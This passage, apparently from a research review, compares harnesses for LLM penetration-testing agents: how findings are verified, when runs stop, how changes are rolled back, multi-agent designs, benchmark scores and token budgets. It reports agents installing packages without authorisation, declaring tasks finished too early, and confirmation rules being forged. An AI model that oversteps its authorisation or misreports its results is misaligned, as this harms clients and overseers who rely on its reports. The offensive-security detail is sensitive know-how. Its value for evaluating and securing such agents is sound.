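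Human reviewers can also reject real findings. Lyu and colleagues' self-judging agent produced 10 real findings, but six needed manual repairs before their demonstrations would run, and a hurried reviewer might have dismissed those six.

### Separating the actor from the judge

Markovic reports on a review of 111 studies that recommends against letting one model both carry out an action and judge whether it succeeded. The evidence supports this advice, but a separate judge helps much less if it relies on the same misleading information as the model that acted.

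Fujiyama and Shamim examined 15 fixed rules for confirming attacks and forged a confirmation from nine of them. They predict that a rule is forgeable exactly when data controlled by the forger reaches the decision and the forger can know the value that decides it. This test correctly classified 16 further rules, but only after the researchers allowed the forger an additional technique in response to one wrong prediction. Without that change, it classified 13 correctly.

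A fixed rule can be easier to fool than a model. The text-matching rule in this study failed when the forger controlled 2% of a server's reply, or about six characters, while the typical model judge failed at 50%. In another test, adding the sentence "no password is returned to the client" made two text-matching rules report exposed sensitive data in 88% of cases.

The safer rules used evidence that a forger couldn't write, such as a secret generated for that run or a separate reading of the server's stored data. Requiring this kind of evidence, or agreement between several weaker signs, cut successful forgeries from 97% to 0%, but it also cut the share of real findings that the system confirmed from 100% to 18%. Adding a third verdict, "escalate", recovered the other 82% by sending them to a person for review. The protection fails if the tested machine is itself hostile, because it receives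 the secret during the test.

Independent checks take work to build. RECEIPT needed about 5,000 lines of Python for one type of weakness, plus two copies of every application. *Antiproof* (2026) reduces the setup work by reusing a test environment for all findings that share a target configuration. The checking programs also need to be checked, and *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) uses a critic model to do this. It gives an example of a weak checking program that only looked for the name of an error in the output, so an exploit script could pass by printing that name.

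The running costs of checking may be modest. In ARTEMIS, the triage module cost less than either the supervisor or the subagents. For a client's test, it seems sensible to spend the most on checking results that will go into the report or that many later steps depend on. A wrong guess about an unimportant open port is easy to correct later.

### Stopping rules

A harness also needs to decide when a run is over. Each common rule can end a run too early or let it continue too long:

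| Rule | If it stops too early | If it stops too late |
|---|---|---|
| Goal confirmed | A false success ends a run that could still reach the goal | The agent keeps changing a target it has already taken over |
| Budget spent | An attack ends a few steps before completion | The client pays for calls that add nothing |
| No progress | The agent abandons a path that needed a new idea | The agent repeats the same failed plan |
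| Limit of scope reached | A harmless redirect ends the test | The agent attacks somebody who never agreed to it |

Models are unreliable at judging when a test is complete. In Lin and colleagues' study, Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, the agent from Cybench, did so in just under two hours. The human professionals had up to ten hours and kept submitting findings throughout. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours by dividing its work into sessions, but it often moved on after reporting a finding. On one service it reported minor configuration problems and missed a critical flaw that 80% of the humans found.

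A budget limit can change which model looks better. Peng and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in two systems. It solved no hard challenges in CTFSOLVER, which strictly limits the number of attempts, and they say the limit cut it off before it could finish. It succeeded in three of eight hard runs in XBow-Comp. The systems differ in other ways too, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

Without a good rule for detecting lack of progress, a run can use a very large number of tool calls. Sub-agent averaged 801 on hard challenges. When its executor reached its limit, it returned too little information to the planner, which then produced nearly the same plan again. Counting new facts would detect this lack of progress better than counting actions, because a stuck agent can still take many actions.

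The scope rule should be the strictest, since stopping an agent too late can harm outsiders. In Lin and colleagues' study, a person watched every agent throughout and could stop its process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. They report that no agent went out of scope, so the study didn't test how quickly the observers would react.

The harness should record which rule ended the run so that the client can tell a finished test from one that ran out of money.

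### Recording and reversing changes

An agent can leave new accounts, edited files and test markers on a client's systems. The review Markovic reports on calls for reversing these changes, measuring how well the cleanup worked, and tracking account lockouts and service disruption.

The harness has to save a setting's old value before the agent changes it so that the setting can be restored. It should also log the intended change in advance, in case the connection drops before the target replies. Undoing changes in reverse order is usually safest because later changes may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agent created an account and then gave it access to a folder, the harness should remove the access before deleting the account.

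Cleanup needs the same independent checking as the attack. The model's output may list an account as deleted even though the command failed, so the harness should query the target and compare its current state with the saved one.

In a lab, the harness can undo the agent's actions by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole machine. On a client's server, that would also erase employees' work since the test began. Some effects can't be undone at all, such as a message somebody has already read or an hour of lost service. A log helps explain these effects afterwards, but the harness has to prevent them.

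The harness should also keep a record of the execution host. Peng and colleagues found that VulnBot and PentestGPT installed outside software packages without authorisation. Such packages can contain malicious code, and they make a result harder to reproduce on a machine that lacks them.

Leftover changes can also create false findings. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, starting each check from a fresh copy removed many of these false findings. A fresh copy may not exist for a client's network, and the change log may then be the only way to tell whether the agent introduced a weakness or it was there before the test.

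## How complete systems are put together

A working harness combines planning, memory, tools and checks, and much can go wrong when information passes between them. Cochise, the Python harness that attacks the GOAD network, is a good first example because a person can read all 630 lines of it. Happe and Cito counted between 1,822 and 9,100 lines of core code in three comparable systems, and the smallest also depends on Claude Code, which they did not count.

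### A round in Cochise

Two components of Cochise, a planner and an executor, call a language model. They share a knowledge record, and the harness logs everything they do.

| Component | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A tree of tasks, written as a text list | The whole run |
| Executor | One task, the commands it has tried and their output | Until that task ends |
| Knowledge record | Findings, and accounts the agent has taken over | The whole run |
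| Log | Every model call, command and output | After the run, for researchers to study |

At the start of a round, the planner receives the task tree, a summary of the last task and the contents of the knowledge record. It revises the tree, chooses a task with a concrete goal and starts a new executor to carry it out. The executor works in a ReAct loop, and both components use reflection to find and fix invalid commands. When the executor judges the task complete or reaches its step limit, it sends the planner a summary. The harness then discards the executor, and the next round begins.

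Each log entry records which part of the harness called the model and how many tokens the call used, so a researcher can work out what share of a run's tokens went to replanning and what share to recovering from failed commands. Happe and Cito also published logs of their own runs and a program that replays them, so others can study the agent without setting up GOAD's five Windows machines.

### What discarding the executor prevents and loses

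A new executor starts with an almost empty context window, so its calls are cheap even after the system has been working for hours. Its context also omits the previous executor's mistakes, which can lead to further errors if they stay in a model's history. Happe and Cito mention garbled reasoning, outdated observations and gradual drift from the assigned task.

The drawback is that a fact is passed on only if a component writes it into the summary, the task tree or the knowledge record. Suppose an executor is checking whether an account can open a shared folder. The output includes a notice that the account's password expires at midnight, but this is irrelevant to the task, so the summary says only that the folder opened. After midnight, every task that uses the account fails, and the planner can't determine why because the notice is only in the log, which the planner doesn't receive.

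Practical lessons can be lost in the same way. If an executor needs six attempts to work out how to give a tool its input, the next executor may repeat all six. But a wrong conclusion that gets into the summary can persist after the executor that reached it has finished.

Happe and Cito don't claim the split is necessary. In pilot runs on GOAD, they also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent with one loop and little support for managing long histories. It completed the first stage of an attack but got no further. They present this as an observation about one pairing of harness and model, and they expect tasks to need less harness as models improve.

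### Three arrangements

Cochise has a planner with executors. The main alternatives are a single agent in a loop and a larger team of agents with different specialities.

| Arrangement | How information passes | Where it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in a loop | It stays in one shared history | The model overlooks it in a long history, or compaction drops it |
| Planner with executors | Task descriptions go down, summaries come back | The task leaves out background, or the summary leaves out a finding |
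| Several specialised agents | Messages, shared files or a shared record | Any handover between agents, especially when several give advice at once |

Researchers disagree about which systems are single-agent and which are multi-agent. Deng and colleagues class Cochise as multi-agent, while *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists it as single-agent. Peng and colleagues count a component as a separate agent if it is a language model with its own role, context window and authority to make decisions. They point out that PentestGPT v2's developers describe it as a single agent, but it has a separate summariser that would be counted as a second agent in other systems.

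The labels also affect claims about which designs are typical. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found that single-agent designs were the most common in its field, but Peng and colleagues say penetration-testing research has mostly explored teams of agents.

A system with several agents needs a way to decide which one runs next. In ARACNE, the order is fixed: a planner writes a task, an interpreter turns it into commands, the program runs them, and a summariser reports back to the planner. This narrows each model's job, but an error at one stage passes to the next unless something catches it. AutoPentest and PTFusion instead use a supervising agent that picks a specialist for each task. This is more flexible, but the supervisor has to process every specialist's results, and an incorrect conclusion it reaches can misdirect all of them.

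The logs that Peng and colleagues read contain several failed handovers. In CHYing, the planner usually proposed two approaches and gave its confidence in each. The agent in charge often took the first and ignored the second, so the system appeared to consider two approaches but explored only one. In H-Pentest, three supervisors advised the same worker, and their advice sometimes conflicted.

Like Cochise, the system called sub-agent has one planner and one executor, but its planner receives only the last three steps and the five latest findings. This limited input may be one reason the planner kept repeating nearly the same plan.

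LuaN1ao avoids much of this by having its agents read and update shared graphs instead of relying on messages. In newmapta, a manager that judges a worker's report inadequate can ask follow-up questions. Cochise's planner can't, because the executor no longer exists by the time the planner reads its summary.

### Fifteen systems on the same challenges

Peng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these arrangements. They chose 13 open-source systems available by 1 January 2026. Each had to have a distinct design and be able to complete a task from start to finish. They added the coding agents Kimi CLI and Claude Code as baselines, each with a short prompt.

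All 15 systems used DeepSeek-v3.2 and attempted the same 22 XBOW challenges twice, for a total of 660 runs. The researchers cleared the agent's history and restored the target before each run. Further experiments with other models, tools and knowledge bases brought the number of logs to more than 1,500. More than 15 people with a background in security spent over four months reading the logs.

At 2, 3 or 5 points per success, depending on difficulty, the most a system could score was 130.

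| System | Agents in use | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Several | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | Several | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Comp | One | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Several | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Kimi CLI (baseline) | One | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code (baseline) | One | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | One | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
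| CyberStrikeAI | One | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | Several | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | Several | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | Several | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | Several | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent | Several | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | Several | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT | Several | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

All three single-agent systems among the 13 finished in the top six, both overall and on the easy and medium challenges alone. Both baselines beat nine of the 13. Only 14 of the 120 runs on hard challenges succeeded.

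Peng and colleagues attribute the single agents' results to the nature of the challenges. Testing a web page involves many quick attempts, each depending on the last reply, and a single agent sees every reply in full. A team that divides the work has to spend effort on handovers, and it may gain little from the division on a short task.

The two highest scores nevertheless belong to teams of agents. CTFSOLVER avoids most handovers between agents. One agent explores the site and suggests possible weaknesses. Several identical agents then each pursue a different suggestion in parallel, much as separate single agents would, and all stop when one succeeds.

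CyberStrikeAI, one of the three single-agent systems in the top six, took sixth place by only one point, which is less than one success on an easy challenge is worth. The other two run on commercial coding agents, Tinyctfer on Claude Code and XBow-Comp on Kimi CLI, so their good results may owe as much to those products' engineering as to having one agent. CyberStrikeAI, the only one of the three built from scratch, scored 55, close to the ten-team average of 51.

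Comparing XBow-Comp with the Kimi CLI baseline is useful because the baseline had XBow-Comp's tools but not its library of skills. XBow-Comp scored five points higher. In the separate test without its knowledge base, it scored 71, one point below the baseline. Its security-specific additions seem to have helped very little on these challenges.

### Tokens and time

Peng and colleagues found that single agents needed fewer model calls but longer ones, because each call resends a growing history. CTFSOLVER limits each of its parallel agents to 30 rounds, so none of them builds up a long history.

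The averages for successful runs with DeepSeek-v3.2 show how this works out for the best team and the best single-agent system:

| Difficulty | System | Model calls | Tokens | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | CTFSOLVER | 61 | 707,000 | 11,600 |
| Easy | XBow-Comp | 29 | 676,000 | 23,000 |
| Medium | CTFSOLVER | 111 | 1,538,000 | 13,900 |
| Medium | XBow-Comp | 47 | 1,523,000 | 32,600 |
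| Hard | CTFSOLVER | 104 | 1,591,000 | 15,300 |
| Hard | XBow-Comp | 52 | 1,918,000 | 36,900 |

On easy and medium challenges, XBow-Comp made less than half as many calls, but each was roughly twice as long, so the two effects almost cancelled out. The figures for hard challenges come from two successes per system and may not be reliable.

With Claude Opus 4.6, however, CTFSOLVER averaged 564,000 tokens on medium challenges and XBow-Comp averaged 1,098,000, although XBow-Comp still made fewer calls. Dividing work among agents can therefore save tokens if they don't repeat what the others have done.

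These averages leave out failed runs, which makes systems that succeed only on short tasks look more efficient than they are. CHYing and H-Pentest used few tokens partly because they solved mostly easy challenges and partly because they discarded much of their history. SickHackShark used unusually many tokens because it kept writing long reports and reading them back into its context.

Running time depended heavily on ordinary engineering choices. On medium challenges, newmapta's successful runs took almost two and a half hours on average, compared with 10 to 12 minutes for CTFSOLVER's. The researchers traced newmapta's delay mainly to the software library it uses to coordinate agents. VulnBot opened a new SSH connection for each command and waited for a 120-second timeout whenever a program prompted for input.

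### A chain of two weaknesses

Long attacks require an agent to connect discoveries, and one medium challenge tested this on a small scale. To get the flag, the agent had to find two weaknesses in a website and use one to make the other work. Peng and colleagues sorted the 30 runs, two for each of the 15 systems, by how far they got:

| Furthest point reached | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find both weaknesses | 10 | 33.33% |
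| Found both but did not combine them | 11 | 36.67% |
| Tried to combine them, but the chain broke | 4 | 13.33% |
| Completed the chain | 5 | 16.67% |

The 16.67% comes from five runs on a single challenge, so it is not a general success rate for chained attacks. CTFSOLVER, LuaN1ao, SickHackShark and the two baselines each completed the chain once in two attempts.

CTFSOLVER succeeded by luck, when one of its parallel agents left a file on the site and another, stuck on a different idea, found the file and worked out how to use it. LuaN1ao and SickHackShark succeeded more deliberately, by recording the first weakness and carrying that record into later steps. Both also came close in their failed runs. LuaN1ao determined that it had to combine the weaknesses, but it had misidentified the site's programming language early on. SickHackShark combined them but then mistook its own test text for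 the flag.

These runs are some evidence that an explicit record helps a weaker model connect findings. The record was less important with a stronger model. Tinyctfer, CyberStrikeAI and XBow-Comp never completed the chain with DeepSeek-v3.2, but all three did so reliably with Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they could connect two findings 150 calls apart.

### How far the comparison generalises

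#### One main model

Using the same model for every system makes the scores easier to compare, but a different model might have produced a different order. Peng and colleagues tested this with two of the 13 systems:

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Comp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

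CTFSOLVER won with four models and lost with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often hit CTFSOLVER's strict limit on attempts. The model can also change how many agents a system uses. XBow-Comp counted as a single agent because it never called its subagent in the main experiment, but with Opus 4.6 it began delegating parts of some harder challenges. In one, the subagent solved a cross-site scripting problem that benefited from a fresh context.

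*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports the same kind of instability on general tasks. No harness led consistently, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another. It also notes that earlier work had not measured whether changing the harness affects a score more than rerunning the same harness does. Two attempts per challenge are too few to distinguish a difference of a few points between systems from variation between runs, because one success on a hard challenge is worth five points.

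Cost probably discouraged a fuller test. The DeepSeek models processed over 10 billion tokens for a little over $700, while the other models processed about 500 million tokens for more than $1,800. At the other models' rate, 10 billion tokens would have cost about $36,000.

#### One benchmark

The researchers picked 22 of the 104 available challenges, leaving out those they considered pure puzzles. All 22 are websites running in isolation. An agent with a short history and one target has little need for a team. The results can't show whether that remains true when an agent has to track passwords and footholds across a company network.

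The importance of the harness seems to vary a great deal with the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether the same models rank in a similar order under different harnesses, with scores near 1 meaning close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

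For multi-machine attacks, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Peng and colleagues. It says single agents get worse as a test grows longer, and that teams help by giving each agent a smaller context. Its evidence includes Incalmo, which far outperformed the best single-agent baseline on simulated networks.

Incalmo, however, uses one language model to make decisions and ordinary programs to carry them out, which is why Peng and colleagues call it a single agent. Its success is therefore weak evidence for teams of agents, but it does support separating strategy from detailed execution, whether or not another agent handles the execution.

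#### Open-source implementations

A low score may come from a bug or an unsuitable setup rather than a bad architecture. CHYing had a memory tool that no agent could reach, and some projects came with hardly any instructions. The original PentestGPT relied on a person to run its commands, so the researchers tested a version that other developers had modified to work alone. That version's 18 points are weak evidence of how useful the original is to a human tester.

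The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can affect the score more than anything in the harness's design. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Peng and colleagues read the code and logs closely, which helps them distinguish broken handovers from poor design, but they couldn't repair and rerun every system.

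The safest conclusion is that adding agents doesn't reliably improve results on short web challenges. The comparison doesn't show that a single agent is better in general, especially since the top two systems in the table are teams of agents.

### Adding one role at a time

A cleaner way to test an arrangement is to start with one agent and add roles. Bouchari and colleagues did this on 30 XBOW challenges covering 14 types of weakness. Their simplest design had only an executor. The second added an evaluator, which judged the executor's reason for each action before the action ran and could send it back for revision. The third added a planner, which first had a reconnaissance component explore the site.

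Each design attempted every challenge three times with GPT-5. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.5, attempted each challenge only once because of usage limits.

| Design | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
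| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | 19 | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

The extra roles didn't help the agent solve any more challenges, but they made it succeed more consistently and cut the cost by about a third. They also nearly tripled the running time. The added consistency is worth having for a client paying for one test, though eight more successful runs in 90 is a modest improvement.

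Based on the logs, a plan seems to have helped because it lets the evaluator check whether each action serves the current goal. Without one, the evaluator can still stop a pointless action, but it assesses each action in isolation. In one run, the executor working alone found a way past a website's input filter by step 31, then spent much of its remaining time searching the site's images for a flag. The full team also ended unsuccessful attempts earlier, after about 40 steps on average.

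The main obstacle was recognising the weakness. The separate planner identified the right one in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the team solved 19 of those. In the other seven, the plan was wrong from the start, so good execution by the rest of the system couldn't help.

The equal totals understate Claude Code's performance, because it solved 19 challenges in one pass, while the three-role team averaged just under 18 per pass and needed three passes to reach 19. Claude Code also used a different model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

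Bouchari and colleagues seem to go too far in suspecting that the shared ceiling of 19 reflects a basic limit in how language models reason about security. PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the full XBOW set with Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning, taking the best of three attempts. The selection of challenges was different, but the gap is a reason to doubt that 63% was the most the model could solve.

### Coding agents as baselines

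Coding agents did well in both studies, but they aren't interchangeable. Dhakal and colleagues ran three of them twice on all 104 XBOW challenges, with GPT-5 and a $0.75 limit per challenge. They put a new random flag in each target so that an agent couldn't succeed by submitting a memorized one.

| Coding agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
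|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

A specialised system that solved 65 challenges in one pass would look better than Pi but worse than Codex. The number of passes matters just as much, since Codex solved 11 more challenges with a second pass. A fair baseline therefore needs the same model, budget and number of passes as the system it is compared with.

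Dhakal and colleagues also tried two security-specific prompts with Codex. Neither beat the prompt it came with.

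## How much the harness adds to the model

A developer who wants a more capable agent can improve the harness or switch to a stronger model. Researchers disagree about how much improving the harness helps, and whether it will still help at all in a few years.

One view is that harnesses mostly make up for weaknesses that models will lose as they improve. Deng and colleagues think this is true of most earlier penetration-testing systems, which summarise old output because early context windows were small and split work among specialised roles because early models had trouble following long instructions. Newer models have less need for either. Happe and Cito see the same trend in their own research, where simpler harnesses with stronger models gradually replaced complex early ones.

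The other position is that parts of the job stay hard however strong the model is, because the difficulty comes from the task. An agent has to decide whether to continue down a path before it can know where the path leads. It also has to keep track of hundreds of facts and tell a real success from output that only looks like one. Deng and colleagues take this view of planning and memory, so they apply it to their own harness while holding the first position about other people's.

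The two positions predict different results. Let S(h, m) be the success rate of harness h with model m. What a full harness adds to a plain shell is then:

Δ(m) = S(full harness, m) − S(plain shell, m)

Δ shrinks toward zero as models improve if the first position is right, but stays large, at least on long tasks, if the second is. A good test would run both harnesses with several generations of models, using the same targets and token budget. Published experiments cover only some of these combinations.

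### Convergence between older systems

Deng and colleagues ran five existing systems on the 104 XBOW challenges with four models, counting the best of three trials:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 36% | 39% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 35% | 37% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 42% | 46% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 44% | 46% |
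| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Gap between best and worst | 12 points | 9 points | 9 points | 9 points |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised each system's score by 6 to 15 points. With GPT-5, the best system scored 9 points higher than the worst. So for these five systems, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of harness, and often more.

Deng and colleagues also argue that the systems converge as models improve. The best system scored 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o and 22.5% higher with GPT-5. In percentage points, the gap shrank by only a quarter. The relative gap shrank by about half because the worst system's score, which it is divided by, was higher with GPT-5.

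Deng and colleagues later tested four of the five systems (all but Cochise) with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning. The gap also stopped shrinking, with 8 to 11 points between the best and worst systems. In all six conditions, the order was PentestAgent, VulnBot, PentestGPT, AutoPT. Scores varied by two or three points between trials, so neighbouring systems could easily have swapped places by chance. The stable order therefore suggests that some differences between the designs persist when the model changes, though all six conditions used the same challenges.

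The evidence from full machines is weaker still. Deng and colleagues report that on the 13 machines of the PentestGPT benchmark, harnesses took over 4–6 machines with GPT-4o and 7–8 with GPT-5, so the range narrowed. The GPT-5 range leaves out Cochise, which took over four machines with every model. With Cochise included, the gap between the best and worst harnesses grew from two machines to four.

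### A plain shell with components added

A more direct measure of Δ comes from the ablation of PentestGPT v2. Deng and colleagues started with a plain shell, a prompt that had the model react to each result, and a sliding window that kept only recent history. They then added the tool layer, the planner and the memory system in turn. The older systems in the lower half of this table used the same model, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

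| Configuration | XBOW challenges | PentestGPT benchmark | GOAD machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Shell and tools | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Shell, tools and planner | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| Shell, tools, planner and memory | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |
| PentestAgent | 61% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| VulnBot | 56% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| PentestGPT | 53% | 8 of 13 | 1 of 5 |
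| AutoPT | 50% | 7 of 13 | 1 of 5 |

The plain shell, which has almost no harness around it, matched or beat PentestGPT and AutoPT on all three benchmarks and tied the best older systems on GOAD. On XBOW, the four older harnesses scored from 4 points below the plain shell to 7 points above it. For these four systems, the results strongly support the first position.

However, the full version of PentestGPT v2 scored 31 points more than the plain shell with the same model, and it took over twice as many GOAD machines. A harness can evidently still add a lot, even if most older ones no longer did.

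#### The order of addition

On XBOW, adding tools to the plain shell raised the score by 14 points, the planner then added 9, and memory added 8. Each later component had fewer failures left to fix, and memory fixed the largest share of those that remained. The tools gained 14 of the 46 points that the plain shell missed (30%), the planner gained 9 of the remaining 32 (28%), and memory gained 8 of the remaining 23 (35%).

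The order in which researchers add components also affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose the planner and the memory system can each stop an agent from repeating a failed login. Whichever one the researchers add first will appear to solve the problem, and the other will appear to add nothing. The second component can also get too much credit if it needs the first to work. PentestGPT v2's memory system chooses facts partly by their position in the planner's tree, so it could hardly have worked without the planner. Some of the 8 points attributed to memory therefore belong to both components.

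The table covers four of the eight combinations in which the three components can be present or absent. It doesn't show how much memory would add to a plain shell with no special tools, which is probably what a developer with a good coding agent would most want to know.

#### Who ran the test

Deng and colleagues tested their own system, so they had more reason to tune it than to improve the plain shell. They set the planner's weights using 30 records from machines outside the benchmark, but ran the older systems with default settings. They acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from them. The older systems also kept their own ways of calling tools, so PentestGPT v2's lead over them reflects both better tools and better planning.

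The sliding window also makes the plain shell a fairly weak baseline. A coding agent that compacts its history would lose fewer facts, so the memory system might add less to it.

Deng and colleagues offer more evidence that planning remains hard. They divide failures into complexity barriers and capability gaps. When they gave agents difficulty estimates, complexity barriers fell from 58% to 27%, while capability gaps did not change. If both percentages are shares of the original failures, the estimates removed nearly a third of all failures.

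If the second position is right, a good harness should also keep its lead as models improve. On XBOW, PentestGPT v2 led the best older system by 24 to 31 points in all six conditions. Extended reasoning left the lead unchanged with GPT-5.2, widened it with Opus 4.5 and narrowed it with Gemini 3 Pro. These results fit this prediction, but they cover only a short period of model development because the three models are from about the same time.

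An earlier study tested a longer list of functions. Huang and colleagues, in *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a paper for the EMNLP conference on language processing, used targeted additions to isolate five of them:

- a memory that all components share
- messages between components
- choosing tools to suit the context
- adaptive planning
- monitoring in real time

The additions substantially improved agents built from separate modules, especially on complex tasks with many steps. This agrees with the GOAD column of the ablation, where only planning and memory made a difference. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so functions that helped them may be redundant for current models.

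### Cochise's scores on GOAD

Happe and Cito's results with Cochise point the other way. The harness has no typed tools, no difficulty estimates and only a simple knowledge record. They ran it on GOAD five times with each of two models:

| Average over five runs | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that took over all three domains | 3 | 3 |
| Accounts taken over per hour | 15.8 | 37.8 |
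| Cost per hour | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Cost per account | $0.11 | $0.74 |

Every run took over at least one domain, so Opus and Gemini would have looked identical if Happe and Cito had reported only domains. Opus took over accounts more than twice as fast as Gemini, but at nearly seven times the cost per account.

Happe and Cito conclude that GOAD has become too easy to measure much further progress, since a minimal harness with a strong model can take over the whole network. They do not think the result makes Cochise's design a good one. Five runs is also a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. PentestGPT v2's results varied less. It took over the same four machines in all three trials, but never the fifth.

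These results are hard to compare with Deng and colleagues' test of Cochise, in which the harness took over one GOAD machine with GPT-4o and two with each of the other models. One of those other models was Gemini 3 Flash, which took over the entire network in Happe and Cito's table, using a harness also called Cochise.

The figures aren't directly comparable. Deng and colleagues used an earlier version of Cochise, which they describe as having specialised attack functions for Active Directory, whereas Happe and Cito describe the current harness as only running commands and returning their output. Deng and colleagues also count machines and take the best of three trials, while Happe and Cito count domains and accounts over five runs. The two sets of runs didn't share a limit on time or tokens.

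The difference in units probably doesn't explain the gap, because someone who fully controls a domain can normally control the machines in it, so controlling three domains would amount to controlling all five machines. The model can't explain much of the gap either, unless its preview version changed between the two studies. The remaining possible causes are the harness version, the prompt, the budget and the lab set-up, and neither paper separates their effects. Gemini 3 Flash's much worse result in the earlier version needs to be explained before Cochise can be cited as proof that the model alone determines performance.

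Happe and Cito expect elaborate harnesses to remain useful even if the strongest models no longer need them. Some organisations can't send client data to an outside provider, so they have to run a smaller model on their own machines. Happe and Cito cite earlier work, including Incalmo, in which a structured harness helped smaller models with attacks on several machines.

### Token budgets

Evaluators limit how many tokens an agent can use, and changing this limit can affect the score as much as adding a new component. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models. Each ran some of its private tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

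As the token budget grew, older models levelled off early, but models released from November 2025 onward kept improving. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, T:

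S(T) ≈ a + b × log₂(T)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so the larger runs might cost roughly $250 each. The relation must eventually stop holding, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

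A harness's token limit can affect how reliably a model solves a task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, solved five of six tasks every time. Each of the six would take a human expert at least eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

#### How a harness changes the budget

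A harness that wastes fewer tokens has the same effect as a larger budget. In the hypothetical case above, halving the tokens needed for the same work would add 5.4 points, even if the agent's reasoning did not improve.

Compaction is the clearest case. In the earlier 150-call example, it cut total token use from about 34 million to 8 million. With a budget of 10 million tokens, an agent with compaction could finish, but one without it would have to stop after about 81 calls. Someone who compared the two without considering the budget might credit the agent with compaction with better planning.

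AISI's own result depends on this part of the harness, because it used a compaction tool so that the models could use the larger budgets. Irregular did something similar. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of the harness and the model. However, older and newer models had the same type of harness, and the newer ones gained more from extra tokens. This is good evidence that using a long run well depends partly on the model, but it doesn't show how the newer models would have done without compaction.

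These gains may also be specific to attack tasks. AISI mentions results from METR, which evaluates AI models, suggesting that some software tasks don't benefit in the same way. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that performance on defensive investigation, where an agent searches a company's records for signs of an attack, does not scale with reasoning budget as it does on attack tasks. Success there depends more on disciplined tool use and knowing which records to search. A harness might help more with those than a larger budget would.

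#### Cost per success

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50.

The figure depends on when the harness stops an attempt. Suppose that, out of ten attempts, four would succeed after spending $4, $7, $8 and $9, a fifth would succeed after $30, and the other five would never succeed:

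| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $49 | $49 |
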